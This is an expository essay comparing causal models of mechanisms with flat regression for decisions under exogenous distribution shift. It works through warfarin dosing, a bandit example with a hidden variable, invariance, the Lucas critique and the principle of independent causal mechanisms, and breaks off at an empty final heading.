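# Robust decisions under exogenous distribution shift: causal models of mechanisms compared with flat regression

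## Decisions, causal models and shifts from outside

Robust decision-making under exogenous distribution shift means acting well in a setting whose data differ from the data one learned from, when the difference has causes outside the decision-maker's control. For example, a hospital adopts a dosing rule that another hospital developed, or a bank keeps using a lending rule in a recession. One approach fits a single regression that predicts the outcome from everything observed, including the action, and picks the action with the best predicted outcome. The other builds a causal model with a separate part for each process that generates the data, so that a change in one process requires revising only one part. Advocates of the causal approach expect its decisions to remain good under shifts that make the regression's decisions bad. Whether they do depends on what changed, what was not recorded,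 and what the decision-maker knows about the new setting.

Dosing warfarin, a drug against blood clots, is a real example. Too little leaves the patient at risk of a clot, too much causes bleeding, and the safe range between them is narrow. Asiimwe and Pirmohamed (2022), in *Ethnic Diversity and Warfarin Pharmacogenomics*, give daily requirements from 0.5 mg to 60 mg. Asiimwe, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Warfarin dosing algorithms*, counted 433 formulas for predicting the right dose, of which 65% were multiple linear regressions. These formulas tend to perform worse on new groups of patients. *A Review of A Priori Regression Models for Warfarin Maintenance Dose Prediction* compared six of them on two new groups, and all six did worse there than on the patients used to derive them. Some loss would occur even without a shift, because a formula always fits its own patients a little too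 well, but differences in clinical practice between the groups may also have contributed.

In the more telling COAG trial, one arm dosed patients with a genetic formula developed in a mostly White population. Asiimwe and Pirmohamed report that African Americans in that arm spent 35.2% of the time in the safe range, compared with 43.5% for African Americans whose doctors used clinical information alone. The trial tested for only two variants of CYP2C9, a gene for an enzyme that breaks down warfarin. *Machine Learning for Prediction of Stable Warfarin Dose* says later analysis found that ignoring other variants, common in people of African ancestry, led to significant overdosing. In the trial as a whole, the combined rate of excessive blood thinning, major bleeding and clots did not differ significantly between the two strategies. COAG had no arm with a causal model, so it doesn't show whether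 such a model would have prevented the problem.

### Policies and how to score them

An *environment* is a setting with its own data distribution, such as a hospital, a region or a period. In each environment the decision-maker observes some features x of a case, takes an action a, and receives a *reward* R, a number that measures how well things turned out. A *policy* π is a rule that maps x to an action, or to a probability for each action. Its value in environment e, Vₑ(π), is the expected reward when π chooses the actions. Its *regret* is the shortfall from the best policy in that environment:

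Regretₑ(π) = max over π′ of Vₑ(π′) − Vₑ(π)

A decision-maker who does not know which environment comes next may instead look at the *worst-case value*, the lowest Vₑ(π) over all environments considered. Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues (2021) make this the quantity to maximise in *Invariant Policy Learning*.

An invented example shows how the scores differ. Suppose a gene variant slows the clearance of a drug, and nobody records who carries it. Doctors choose between a standard and a reduced dose. The reward is 1 if the patient ends up in the safe range and 0 otherwise. The table gives the expected reward.

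| | Standard dose | Reduced dose |
|---|---|---|
| Patients without the variant | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Carriers of the variant | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Hospital A (20% carriers) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Hospital B (60% carriers) | 0.44 | 0.62 |

The standard dose is the best policy in hospital A, but in hospital B it scores 0.44 where the reduced dose would score 0.62, a regret of 0.18. The reduced dose has a regret of 0.14 in A, but its worst-case value across the two hospitals is 0.54, compared with 0.44 for the standard dose, so a cautious doctor who might end up in either hospital would choose it. Giving the standard dose to a random quarter of patients and the reduced dose to the rest has a higher worst-case value, since it scores 0.575 in both hospitals. A policy can therefore have the highest worst-case value without being the best policy in either hospital.

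### Structural causal models and interventions

In the example, patients respond to each dose in the same way in both hospitals, and only the share of carriers differs. A *structural causal model* (SCM) makes this kind of structure explicit. It is a set of equations, one per variable:

Xᵢ := fᵢ(paᵢ, εᵢ)

Here paᵢ stands for the variable's direct causes, or parents, and εᵢ is a noise term for everything else that bears on it. Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, reads the sign := as an assignment from right to left: changing a cause changes its effect, and changing the effect does nothing to the cause. An arrow from each parent to its child gives the *graph* of the model, which in the standard case has no cycles. Each equation with its noise describes one *mechanism*, the process that sets a variable given its causes, and one can write it as a conditional probability P(vᵢ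 | paᵢ). If the noise terms are independent of one another, the joint distribution is the product of the mechanisms:

P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | pa₁) × … × P(vₙ | paₙ)

This *causal factorisation* saves space. A full table for 20 yes-or-no variables needs 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 numbers. If the variables form a chain in which each depends only on the one before, 39 are enough.

Probability theory allows factorising in any order, so saving space does not require causality. For patients on a fixed dose, P(carrier) × P(outcome | carrier) and P(outcome) × P(carrier | outcome) describe the same data equally well. But when the share of carriers differs between hospitals A and B, only P(carrier) changes in the causal order, whereas both factors change in the reverse order.

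An *intervention* replaces one factor and leaves the others unchanged. A hard intervention, written do(Vᵢ = v), fixes a variable at a constant and so deletes the arrows into it. A soft intervention replaces the variable's conditional distribution with a different one. The policy is a factor, P(a | x), so adopting a new policy is an intervention. Moving to a hospital with a different mix of patients is also an intervention.

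A *factorised model* stores the mechanisms separately, so one can replace a single mechanism without refitting the rest. Someone who has the first two rows of the table and learns that 60% of patients in hospital B are carriers can compute 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.44 for the standard dose and 0.62 for the reduced one, without any outcome data from hospital B. Someone must, however, have measured carrier status alongside outcomes elsewhere. The calculation also assumes that the response to the dose stays the same when the mix of patients changes. This is an instance of the principle of independent causal mechanisms, under which mechanisms neither inform nor influence one another. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, treat shifts as interventions, but name selection bias and changes in the set of variables as cases that this description does not naturally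 cover.

### Hidden variables and common effects

A *hidden variable*, like carrier status in the example, affects the outcome but is not recorded. If doctors see signs of the variable and choose the dose accordingly, the data combine the effect of the dose with the effect of the variable. If the variable also influences a recorded feature, that feature becomes a proxy for it, and the quality of the proxy may differ between environments. Saengkyongam and colleagues study this second problem, and assume that past actions depended only on recorded features.

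To tell from a graph when such a proxy is unstable, one needs to know that conditioning on a common effect links its causes, even when nothing else connects them. Suppose an overdose and a stomach ulcer each occur in one patient in ten, independently, and that a patient bleeds exactly when at least one of them is present. Among all patients, knowing whether a patient had an overdose doesn't change the chance of an ulcer. Among patients who bleed, the chance of an ulcer is 0.10/0.19, or about 53%, and it rises to 100% for those who did not have an overdose.

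The general rule is called *d-separation*. A path through a graph carries association unless something blocks it. In a chain (X → C → Y) or a fork (X ← C → Y), conditioning on the middle variable C blocks the path. In a collider (X → C ← Y), the path is blocked until we condition on C or on any variable downstream of C.

Saengkyongam and colleagues add the environment to the graph as a node e, with arrows to every variable whose mechanism differs between environments. One of their examples contains the path e → X¹ ← U → R, where U is hidden, X¹ is recorded and R is the reward. In a hospital, X¹ might be a laboratory reading that depends on both the patient's genes U and the local laboratory's procedure. Given the reading, the identity of the hospital carries information about the genes and therefore about the reward, so the same reading can predict different rewards in different hospitals.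 A set of recorded features is called invariant if conditioning on it leaves no such path open from e to R, and one family of robust policies is built on these sets.

### Flat regression

*Flat regression* takes all recorded cases (xᵢ, aᵢ, rᵢ) from all training environments, pools them, and fits one function f to them, typically by choosing from some class of functions the one that minimises

Σᵢ (rᵢ − f(xᵢ, aᵢ))²

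The policy then takes, for each x, the action with the highest f(x, a). The function f may be linear or a large neural network. The method is called "flat" because it has no causal structure. It treats every input alike, whether the input is a cause of the reward, an effect of something hidden, or peculiar to the local laboratory.

Given enough data and a flexible function class, f approaches the average reward for each x and a in the pooled data, and that average depends on the makeup of the pool. Suppose that doctors in hospitals A and B had assigned the two doses by coin flip. With equal numbers of patients from each hospital, flat regression estimates 0.56 for the standard dose and 0.58 for the reduced dose, so it picks the reduced dose. With three quarters of the patients from A, the estimates are 0.62 and 0.56, so it picks the standard dose. A bigger network would only estimate the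 same averages more precisely, because the recorded data don't distinguish carriers from other patients.

### Shifts from outside and shifts of one's own making

A distribution shift is *exogenous* when the decision-maker's own actions did not cause it. Fybish and Susnjak (2026), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give the example of a hospital's population ageing. A *performative*, or *endogenous*, shift is caused by deploying the model. In their examples, a triage system changes which patients arrive, and a readmission model flags a patient as high-risk, so staff intervene and the predicted readmission never happens. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes customers who change their finances to suit a credit-scoring model. An action's ordinary effect on its own reward, such as what a dose does to a patient's blood, is not a shift because it is already part of the reward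 mechanism.

Real shifts are often mixtures. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, write the data distribution at time t, after the deployment of a model θ, as

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ) D(θ) + αₜ Pₜ

where D(θ) is the population's response to the model, Pₜ is whatever the outside world contributes, and αₜ, between 0 and 1, sets the proportions. At αₜ = 1 the shift is wholly exogenous. They also analyse the obvious remedy, retraining on the latest data. For well-behaved loss functions, their guarantee for a mostly exogenous shift does not depend on how strongly people react to the model, but it weakens as the best model moves further between rounds. Retraining copes with slow drift and does badly when shifts are unpredictable. A dosing rule that arrives in a new hospital has made one large jump, and there may be no local outcomes yet to retrain on. That is the situation in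 which a causal model might earn its extra assumptions.

"Exogenous" also has a technical meaning. In an SCM, the exogenous variables are the noise terms εᵢ, the inputs that the model does not explain. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) accordingly uses "exogenous drift" for a change in the noise or in variables without parents. But a shift that is exogenous in the sense of coming from outside can affect any mechanism, including one in the middle of the graph.

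### Covariate, label and concept shift

Machine learning usually sorts shifts by what happens to the joint distribution of features X and outcome Y. Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, give the standard definitions:

- *Covariate shift*: P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays the same.
- *Label shift*: P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) stays the same, as when a disease is more common in one region.
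- *Concept shift*: P(Y | X) changes, as when doctors adopt new diagnostic criteria.

Which mechanism each kind of shift replaces depends on the direction of causation. If the features cause the outcome, the causal factors are P(X) and P(Y | X), so covariate shift replaces the mechanisms that generate the features and concept shift replaces the mechanism that generates the outcome. If the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms, the causal factors are P(Y) and P(X | Y), and label shift replaces P(Y). This usually changes P(Y | X) too. For example, if a test is right for 90% of sick people and 90% of healthy people, a positive result means a 50% chance of disease where one person in ten has it, and a 90% chance where half the people do. P(Y | X) differs between the two populations even though the test's accuracy for sick and healthy people, P(X | Y), is the same.

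Whether a shift counts as concept shift or covariate shift can also depend on which variables were recorded. In the dosing example, the average reward of the standard dose falls from 0.68 to 0.44 between hospitals. Without genetic data, this is concept shift. If the hospitals had recorded carrier status, it would be covariate shift, because P(reward | carrier status, dose) does not change. Barboza and colleagues prove more generally that when only the distribution of a common cause C changes, the effect of an action given C stays the same, while its average effect over the population can change. Concept shift in the recorded data is therefore weak evidence that the outcome's own mechanism has changed, since the distribution of an unmeasured variable may have changed instead.

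### Predicting an outcome and choosing an action

A policy can choose the best action without accurately predicting the outcome of each one, as long as it ranks the actions correctly. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (Fernández-Loría and Provost, 2021) makes this point for a choice between treating and not treating. The average effect of treatment for people with features x is τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x], where Y(1) and Y(0) are the outcomes with and without treatment. The best action depends only on whether τ(x) is above zero.

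In hospital B, the true values are 0.44 for the standard dose and 0.62 for the reduced one. Predictions of 0.20 and 0.30 are badly wrong but still lead to the right dose, whereas predictions of 0.55 and 0.54 are much closer but lead to the wrong one. Fernández-Loría and Provost conclude that one should train and judge models by regret where possible, and that data distorted by hidden variables can sometimes support decisions just as well as clean experimental data. *Causal Ordering Without Effect Estimation* (2022) adds that methods for removing such distortion can make effect estimates worse overall by increasing their variance.

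A distribution shift can also make predictions wrong without changing the best policy. If every patient in a new hospital did ten points worse under either dose, all predictions from the old hospital would be wrong, but the better dose would be the same. Comparisons of prediction error can therefore exaggerate how much a causal model improves decisions. Richens and Everitt restrict their analysis to tasks in which some distribution shift changes the best policy.

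## How flat regression fails: a worked example

Saengkyongam and colleagues give a small example, with one hidden variable, two recorded features and two actions, in which an outside shift changes the best policy. With simple numbers, we can calculate each approach's exact reward before and after the shift.

### The set-up

Let U, X₂ and e₁ be independent standard normal variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Nobody records U. The decision-maker sees X₂ and also X₁, a noisy reading of U:

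X₁ = gU + e₁

The reward is X₂ + U for action 0 and −(X₂ + U) for action 1, so action 0 is better whenever X₂ + U is positive. Choosing by coin flip earns 0 on average, while someone who could see U would earn 1.13. The number g is a parameter of the environment that equals 1 in training. The shift changes only g, to −1. The original example also adds noise to the reward, but the noise averages out and doesn't affect the values below.

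In a medical example, let U be how fast a patient's body clears a drug and X₁ a laboratory's measure of it. One laboratory reports the clearance rate, so a high number means fast clearance, while another reports how long the drug stays in the blood, so a high number means slow clearance. A formula fitted to the first laboratory's numbers gives reversed predictions for the second laboratory's patients, although neither the patients nor the drug have changed.

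### The flat rule and its value

Suppose the training data contain both actions, assigned at random, and that the regression has separate slopes for each action. With enough data it estimates the average reward given X₁ and X₂, which for action 0 is X₂ + E[U | X₁]. When g = 1, X₁ is the sum of two independent variables with equal variance, so on average half of any reading comes from U, and E[U | X₁] = X₁/2. The predicted reward is X₂ + X₁/2 for action 0 and the negative of that for action 1. The flat rule is therefore:

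choose action 0 if X₂ + X₁/2 > 0

No rule based on X₁ and X₂ does better in training. To find what this one earns for other values of g, write W = X₂ + U and T = X₂ + X₁/2. The reward is W when T is positive and −W when T is negative. Since W and T are jointly normal with mean 0, W equals T × Cov(W, T)/Var(T) plus a remainder that is independent of T and averages out. The expected reward is therefore the average of |T| times Cov(W, T)/Var(T). A normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation σ has an average absolute value of σ√(2/π), so the expected reward comes to √(2/π) × Cov(W, T)/√Var(T). Here the covariance is 1 + g/2 and the variance of T is 1 + (g² + 1)/4, which gives

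V(g) = √(2/π) × (1 + g/2) / √(1 + (g² + 1)/4)

This is 0.98 in training and 0.33 when g becomes −1. A rule that ignores X₁ and chooses action 0 whenever X₂ is positive earns √(2/π), or 0.80, in both environments, because g does not affect what it earns.

More training data would not help, since these figures are already for unlimited data and the weight of 1/2 on X₁ is exactly right for the training environment. Saengkyongam and colleagues describe the trained policy as harmful after the shift. With these numbers, the policy still does better than a coin flip because its use of X₂ remains sound, but it would do much better without X₁.

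### Where the flat rule still wins

The flat rule beats the X₂ rule when (1 + g/2)/√(1 + (g² + 1)/4) is greater than 1. Squaring both sides gives

1 + g + g²/4 > 1 + g²/4 + 1/4

and everything cancels except g > 1/4. So g can fall from 1 to just above 0.25, a loss of almost three quarters of the reading's sensitivity to U, and the flat rule will still be the better of the two.

| New g | Flat rule | X₂ rule | Best rule for that g | Best weight on X₁ |
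|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −0.21 | 0.80 | 1.10 | −0.30 |
| −2 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.07 | −0.40 |
| −1 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.98 | −0.50 |
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 2.5 | 1.07 | 0.80 | 1.09 | 0.34 |

Some shifts help the flat rule. At g = 2.5 it performs better than it did in training, because X₁ indicates U more clearly and a slightly wrong weight does little harm. At g = 0, X₁ is pure noise, yet following it loses only 0.09. The losses become serious when g turns negative, and below g = −2 the flat rule does worse than a coin flip.

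The X₂ rule has a different weakness. It always earns 0.80, even where X₁ is very informative. Its regret is 0.18 at g = 1 and approaches 0.33 as |g| grows, while the flat rule's regret approaches 1.93 as g becomes very negative. Saengkyongam and colleagues found a similar contrast when they simulated this kind of model with 10,000 training observations from two or six environments. On unseen environments, the worst regret stayed bounded for the policy that used X₂ alone but not for the policy that used both features.

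### Recomputing the rule for a known g

A decision-maker who knows the new g need not settle for 0.80. For any g, the best estimate of U from the reading is

E[U | X₁] = gX₁/(g² + 1)

so the best rule chooses action 0 when X₂ + gX₁/(g² + 1) is positive. At g = −1 this becomes X₂ − X₁/2 > 0, and the rule earns 0.98 again. In general the recomputed rule earns √(2/π) × √(1 + g²/(g² + 1)), which is never below 0.80.

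The recalculation changes only the equation for X₁ and keeps the distributions of U and X₂ and the reward equation from training. Adjusting the regression weight by intuition would be risky. If g doubles from 1 to 2, X₁ predicts U more accurately, but its correct weight falls from 0.5 to 0.4 because the same value of U now produces a larger value of X₁.

The calculation also depends on getting g right. Someone who recomputes for g = −1 when g is still 1 earns 0.33, the same as the flat rule earns when g has changed to −1. If the only options are to trust a guess about the sign of g completely or to ignore X₁, the guess is worth trusting only if it has at least a 72% chance of being right.

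### Why unlabelled data do not reveal the shift

Here we cannot find the new g by looking at the new patients' features before treating anyone. U is symmetric around 0, so −U + e₁ has the same distribution as U + e₁. In both environments X₁ is normal with mean 0 and variance 2, and independent of X₂. The joint distribution of X₁ and X₂ is therefore identical at g = 1 and g = −1, so no test on the features alone can distinguish the two, however much data it uses.

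In the recorded variables, this is concept shift without covariate shift. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) calls adaptation impossible in this situation without labelled data from the new environment, and *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) makes the same point about detecting such a shift. A monitor that compares incoming feature distributions with those in training would raise no alarm here while the flat rule lost two thirds of its value.

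Unlabelled data are more useful when combined with assumptions. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in a new environment can be estimated from unlabelled data if and only if the old labelled data, the new inputs and assumptions about the shift together allow only one relation between inputs and labels. In the example, assuming that only g has changed leaves two possible values of g, because the variance of X₁ is g² + 1 and unlabelled data therefore give the size of g but not its sign. With the further assumption that g is positive, its exact value can be calculated.

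Measuring another variable can also settle the matter. In *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, Goddard and Xiang (2026) study classification problems in which the process that generates the label changes, but some recorded effect of the label keeps its mechanism. Suppose a blood marker averages 10 in people with a disease and 4 in people without it, in every city. If it averages 7 in a new city, we can infer that half the people there have the disease without diagnosing anyone. Goddard and Xiang do this calculation separately for each value of the other features to recover the new relation between features and label. A similar method would work for the bandit if there were another reading, X₃, equal to U plus independent noise, whose mechanism never changed. The average of X₁ × X₃ would then equal g, including its sign.

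Failing that, a few outcomes are enough to find the sign of g in this simple model. The decision-maker can calculate U by subtracting X₂ from the reward after action 0, or by a similar calculation after action 1, and then check whether X₁ and U tend to have the same sign. If g is known to be either 1 or −1, adding up the products X₁ × U over five treated patients gives the right sign about 96% of the time, and over ten patients 99.5% of the time. Noise in the reward would lower these success rates. So few patients are enough only because the causal model leaves just one thing unknown about the new environment, the sign of g.

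### Dropping an input and replacing a mechanism

The example shows two ways a causal model can help. One is to drop an unstable input, as the X₂ rule does, and the other is to replace the mechanism that changed and recompute the policy. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, lists both: learning features whose relation to the reward is the same in every environment, and combining stable mechanisms from old environments with a little information from the new one.

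To drop an unstable input, a decision-maker must know which input is unstable but not how it will behave next. This approach suits someone who must commit to a policy before seeing the new environment. If all they know is that g is 1 or −1, no policy has a higher worst-case value than the X₂ rule. Averaged over the two environments, X₁ carries no information about U, so no policy can average more than 0.80 across them, and a policy's worst-case value cannot exceed its average. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove a general theorem of this kind for policies built on invariant sets.

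Replacing a mechanism can recover the full 0.98, but it requires knowing the new mechanism and having a model of how the hidden variable affects the reward. The replacement may come from another environment. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) describes a case with two source environments. In one, the reward depends on a side measurement in the same way as in the new environment, and the other has the same distribution of that measurement as the new environment. Neither resembles the new environment as a whole, but together they determine its best policy.

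In an intermediate case, the decision-maker knows roughly how the mechanism might change. In *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms*, Avery, Pendse and Jensen (2025) split a causal model into mechanisms they consider well identified and those they consider uncertain. They give each uncertain mechanism a range, for instance by fitting its equation separately in several cities, and look for the policy with the highest worst-case value over those ranges.

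In the bandit, whether X₁ is worth using depends on the range of possible values of g. If g can be anywhere from −1 to 1, the range includes 0, where no policy earns more than 0.80, so the X₂ rule has the highest possible worst-case value. If g must lie between 0.5 and 2, the flat rule earns at least 0.87, and dropping X₁ would be a mistake. A decision-maker who drops every input whose mechanism might change, without considering how much it might change, can do worse than flat regression.

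### The argument as four premises

The general case for a causal model over flat regression needs all of the following to be true:

1. The shift leaves intact the mechanisms that matter for the choice.
2. Flat regression mixes changed mechanisms with unchanged ones.
3. A learner can tell the changed mechanisms from the unchanged ones.
4. The flat model's loss exceeds what the causal model gives up.

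In the bandit, the first premise is true by construction because the reward equation stays the same. If the two actions swapped their effects, the X₂ rule would earn −0.80, despite having been stable in earlier environments. A decision-maker could still recover by replacing the reward mechanism, but only after learning that it had changed. They could not learn this from their knowledge of the other mechanisms, even if that knowledge still held.

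The second premise is true because the weight of 1/2 on X₁ combines how much U varies, how the reading depends on U, and how U affects the reward. The regression stores only the combined number. As in the hospital example, that number also depends on the mix of training data. With equal amounts of data from g = 1 and g = −1, the weights on X₁ cancel and flat regression learns the X₂ rule on its own. With three quarters of the data from g = 1, the weight is 1/4, and the resulting rule earns 0.94 at g = 1 and 0.56 at g = −1.

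Flat regression works if the data include U, because it then puts no weight on X₁ and earns 1.13 whatever happens to g. Saengkyongam and colleagues show more generally that pooling is optimal when the recorded features account for every effect of the environment on the reward. Flat regression also works under pure covariate shift. If the mean of X₂ rises from 0 to 1 and g stays at 1, the flat rule earns 1.29, compared with 1.17 for the X₂ rule, and is still the best available. Liao and colleagues make the same point about contextual bandits without hidden variables, but caution that the training data may contain too few of the cases that become common.

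The third premise is the hardest to establish from data. Suppose a rival model has no U, and X₁ is a real cause of the reward. The reward for action 0 is X₂ + X₁/2 plus independent noise with variance 1/2. This model generates exactly the same training data as the original one, but under it the flat rule stays optimal when the way X₁ arises changes, and dropping X₁ only makes the rule worse. Even unlimited data from a single training environment cannot distinguish the two models, so the decision to drop X₁ has to rest on background knowledge or on a second environment in which the relation visibly differs.

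Data from several environments doesn't entirely remove the difficulty, because a relation that was stable in all of them may still break in the next. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) state in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* that no amount of data from the old environments can establish that a set of features will be invariant in the new one.

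Whether the fourth premise is true depends on the probability of the shift as well as its size. Dropping X₁ loses 0.18 if g stays at 1 and gains 0.47 if g becomes −1, so it helps on average only if the chance of a reversal is above about 28%. A decision-maker who cares about the worst case would drop X₁ at any chance above zero.

Kostin and colleagues show the same trade-off in predicting an outcome from two causes and two effects. The shift adds a constant t to both causes and one of the effects. A regression on all four features has a mean squared error of 1/3 + t²/9 in the new environment. Dropping the shifted effect gives an error of 1/2 for any t, so it reduces the error only when t is above about 1.22. Using only the two causes gives an error of 1, because it also drops the effect that did not shift. Someone who knew t could subtract it from the shifted effect, keep all four features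 and have an error of 1/3 for any t.

Evidence from real data casts some doubt on this premise. Kostin and colleagues report that ordinary regression-style training frequently beats invariance methods on realistic benchmarks, partly because the invariant features alone often predict too weakly. When Saengkyongam and colleagues tried their method on real warfarin records, it did about as well as methods that ignored the environments. It outperformed them on most test environments only after the researchers removed the genetic features and added an artificial one whose relation to the right dose changed across environments, much as X₁ does here.

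## Independent causal mechanisms

The first premise was that the shift leaves intact the mechanisms that matter for the choice. Its usual support is the principle of independent causal mechanisms (ICM), which Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, divide into two parts:

- *Influence*: changing one mechanism does not change any other.
- *Information*: knowing some of the mechanisms tells us nothing about the rest.

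One part of the principle can hold without the other. If two laboratories own the same model of blood analyser, we can learn a lot about one machine from how the other turns samples into readings. But either laboratory could replace its machine without affecting the other laboratory's.

Someone who applies a policy at a new hospital relies mainly on the influence part of the principle. This part implies that one mechanism can change while the others remain usable, but not that only one will change or that the mechanism that produces the reward will stay the same. The principle alone therefore does not establish the first premise.

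Independence of mechanisms also differs from statistical independence of variables, which concerns whether their values are related across cases. Many variables in a causal graph are correlated even when all the mechanisms are independent. In the dosing example, carrier status is correlated with outcome because carriers do badly on the standard dose. But the share of carriers in a hospital can change without changing the effect of the dose on a carrier, and vice versa.

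### Altitude and temperature

Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. A station's altitude A affects its average annual temperature T. The two countries have different terrain, so P(A) differs, but the physics that makes high places cold is the same, so P(T | A) should be nearly the same in both. P(A | T), the distribution of altitudes among stations with a given temperature, need not be similar in the two countries.

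Suppose, for example, that the average temperature is 15 °C at sea level and falls by 6 °C per kilometre of altitude, with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C among stations at the same altitude. Station altitudes are normally distributed with a mean of 500 m in a low-lying country and 1,500 m in a mountainous one, and a standard deviation of 250 m in both. The expected temperature at 1,000 m is then 9 °C in both countries, but a station at 9 °C has an expected altitude of 750 m in the low-lying country and 1,250 m in the mountainous one.

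Estimating altitude from temperature combines the reading with the country's typical altitudes, so P(A | T) depends on both physics and terrain. A regression of altitude on temperature from one country would be off by 500 m in the other, at any temperature. As with the dosing table, someone who stored the two factors separately could correct the estimate using only a list of the new country's station altitudes.

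Even P(T | A) does not transfer to every country. It can transfer between Austria and Switzerland, which lie at about the same latitude, but a station at 1,000 m in Ecuador is much warmer than one at 1,000 m in Austria. Adding latitude as a second cause of temperature would account for much of that difference.

### From autonomy to independent mechanisms

Economists worked on this problem long before machine learning researchers did. In 1944 Trygve Haavelmo, using a term from Ragnar Frisch, called a relation *autonomous* if it still holds when other parts of the system change. His example was a car on a flat, dry road. Speed tests can establish a precise relation between gas pedal position and top speed, but that relation stops holding when some part of the engine changes. The laws of friction and thermodynamics are autonomous because they hold whatever happens to the engine.

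Haavelmo treated autonomy as a matter of degree, with a relation being more autonomous if it holds under a wider range of changes. He also distinguished autonomy from persistence, since a fragile relation can look stable for years if nothing disturbs it.

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas turned this concern into a criticism of how governments used economic models. They usually estimated equations for consumption, investment and wages from past data, and then simulated them under different policies. But the equations summarise decisions by people who look ahead. When a policy changes what people expect, they decide differently, and the equations change too.

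Lucas's first example uses Milton Friedman's theory that people spend a fixed share k of the income they expect to last. Actual income also has temporary ups and downs, so a regression of spending on actual income estimates

k × Var(lasting income) / (Var(lasting income) + Var(temporary income))

If k is 0.9 and lasting income accounts for three quarters of the variance, the regression slope is 0.675. If the government then starts making irregular one-off payments and that share falls to half, the slope falls to 0.45, although k has not changed. Like the weight on X₁ in the bandit, the slope is an unstable mixture, in this case of k and lasting income's share of the variance. Lucas added that good short-term forecasts are no evidence that a model can evaluate policies, since forecasters keep adjusting their equations to recent errors. Economists have disagreed about how much the critique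 matters in practice, and Keynesians disputed that it explained the inflation and unemployment of the 1970s.

*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) applied the idea to machine learning, for the case of one cause and one effect. In its terms, prediction is *causal* when the input is the cause and *anticausal* when the input is the effect. Recognising handwritten digits is anticausal, because the writer's intention to write a 7 causes the image. If the mechanism and the distribution of the cause carry no information about each other, extra unlabelled inputs should not help causal prediction but may help anticausal prediction. Results from three earlier studies supported this hypothesis.

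The same paper warns that a rule fitted to limited data may need changing even under pure covariate shift, because the fitting procedure may have chosen a simple function that is accurate only where training inputs were common.

### Measuring the information that mechanisms share

The information part needs a definition of how much one mechanism reveals about another. Ordinary statistics has no obvious one, since a mechanism is a fixed rule and not a random variable. *Learning Independent Causal Mechanisms* (2017) summarises a solution by Janzing and Schölkopf. Write each mechanism as a string of bits, and let K(x) be the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the string x, known as its *Kolmogorov complexity*. The information that two mechanisms share is

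I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y)

and the mechanisms are independent if this is zero, so that describing them together saves no space. If the conversion table of each blood analyser takes 1,000 bits and the two machines are identical, one description serves for both and they share about 1,000 bits. Two unrelated machines would need 2,000 bits and share none.

Kolmogorov complexity is not computable, as *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) points out, so anyone applying the principle of independent causal mechanisms has to use a substitute. *Causal versions of Maximum Entropy and Principle of Insufficient Reason* (2021) calls that principle informal and lists several ways to make it precise, including the hypothesis about unlabelled data.

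*From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) explains another substitute, which applies when the effect is an increasing function of the cause, Y = f(X), and both lie between 0 and 1. If the distribution of X is unrelated to the slope of f in the causal direction, then in the reverse direction the distribution of Y will be related to the slope of the inverse function. For example, let X be uniform and f(x) = x². The density of X is flat and contains no information about f, but the density of Y is 1/(2√y), which is exactly the slope of the inverse function √y. Values of Y are concentrated near 0 because f is flat there.

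Such asymmetries can help identify which variable is the cause. They are weaker evidence about transfer, because two mechanisms that share no information may still both change later.

### Sparse mechanism shift

Deriving the first premise from the principle also requires an assumption about how many mechanisms a typical shift changes. Schölkopf and colleagues (2021) propose the *sparse mechanism shift* hypothesis, according to which small changes in a distribution usually affect only a few factors of the causal factorisation. The same change would usually affect many factors of a non-causal factorisation. Because the hypothesis is about what usually happens, a single counterexample does not refute it.

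A shift that changes only a few mechanisms can still change nearly everything in the data. *Causal Network Discovery from Interventional Count Data with Latent Linear DAGs* (2026) shows this for genes that regulate one another, where changing one gene's mechanism can change the average activity of many genes downstream. Likewise, in a chain of 20 variables, a new distribution for the first can alter the distributions of all 20, while 19 of the 20 factors stay the same. Counting the variables that look different in a new hospital is therefore a poor way to judge how much of a causal model still holds.

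*Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (Garg, Stettler and colleagues, 2026) builds the hypothesis into a statistical model of answers to the World Values Survey from 2017 to 2022, treating each country as an environment. The model assumes that a few hidden factors produce the answers in the same way everywhere, and that countries differ in the mechanisms that set those factors. The prior gives higher probability to fewer changed mechanisms per country, but allows several at once. It also rules out negligible changes, because limited data could not distinguish them from no change.

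The fitted model has factors that Garg and colleagues interpret as economic hardship, demographics and cultural conservatism, with arrows from the first two to the third. The factors match an established map of cultural differences between countries. Garg and colleagues also had a language model generate a version of a US political survey with known interventions, and their method recovered the structure behind it. These results suggest that sparsity is a useful assumption for finding an interpretable model, but they do not test whether real countries differ in only a few mechanisms, because the prior favoured that answer.

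### Does the causal model adapt faster?

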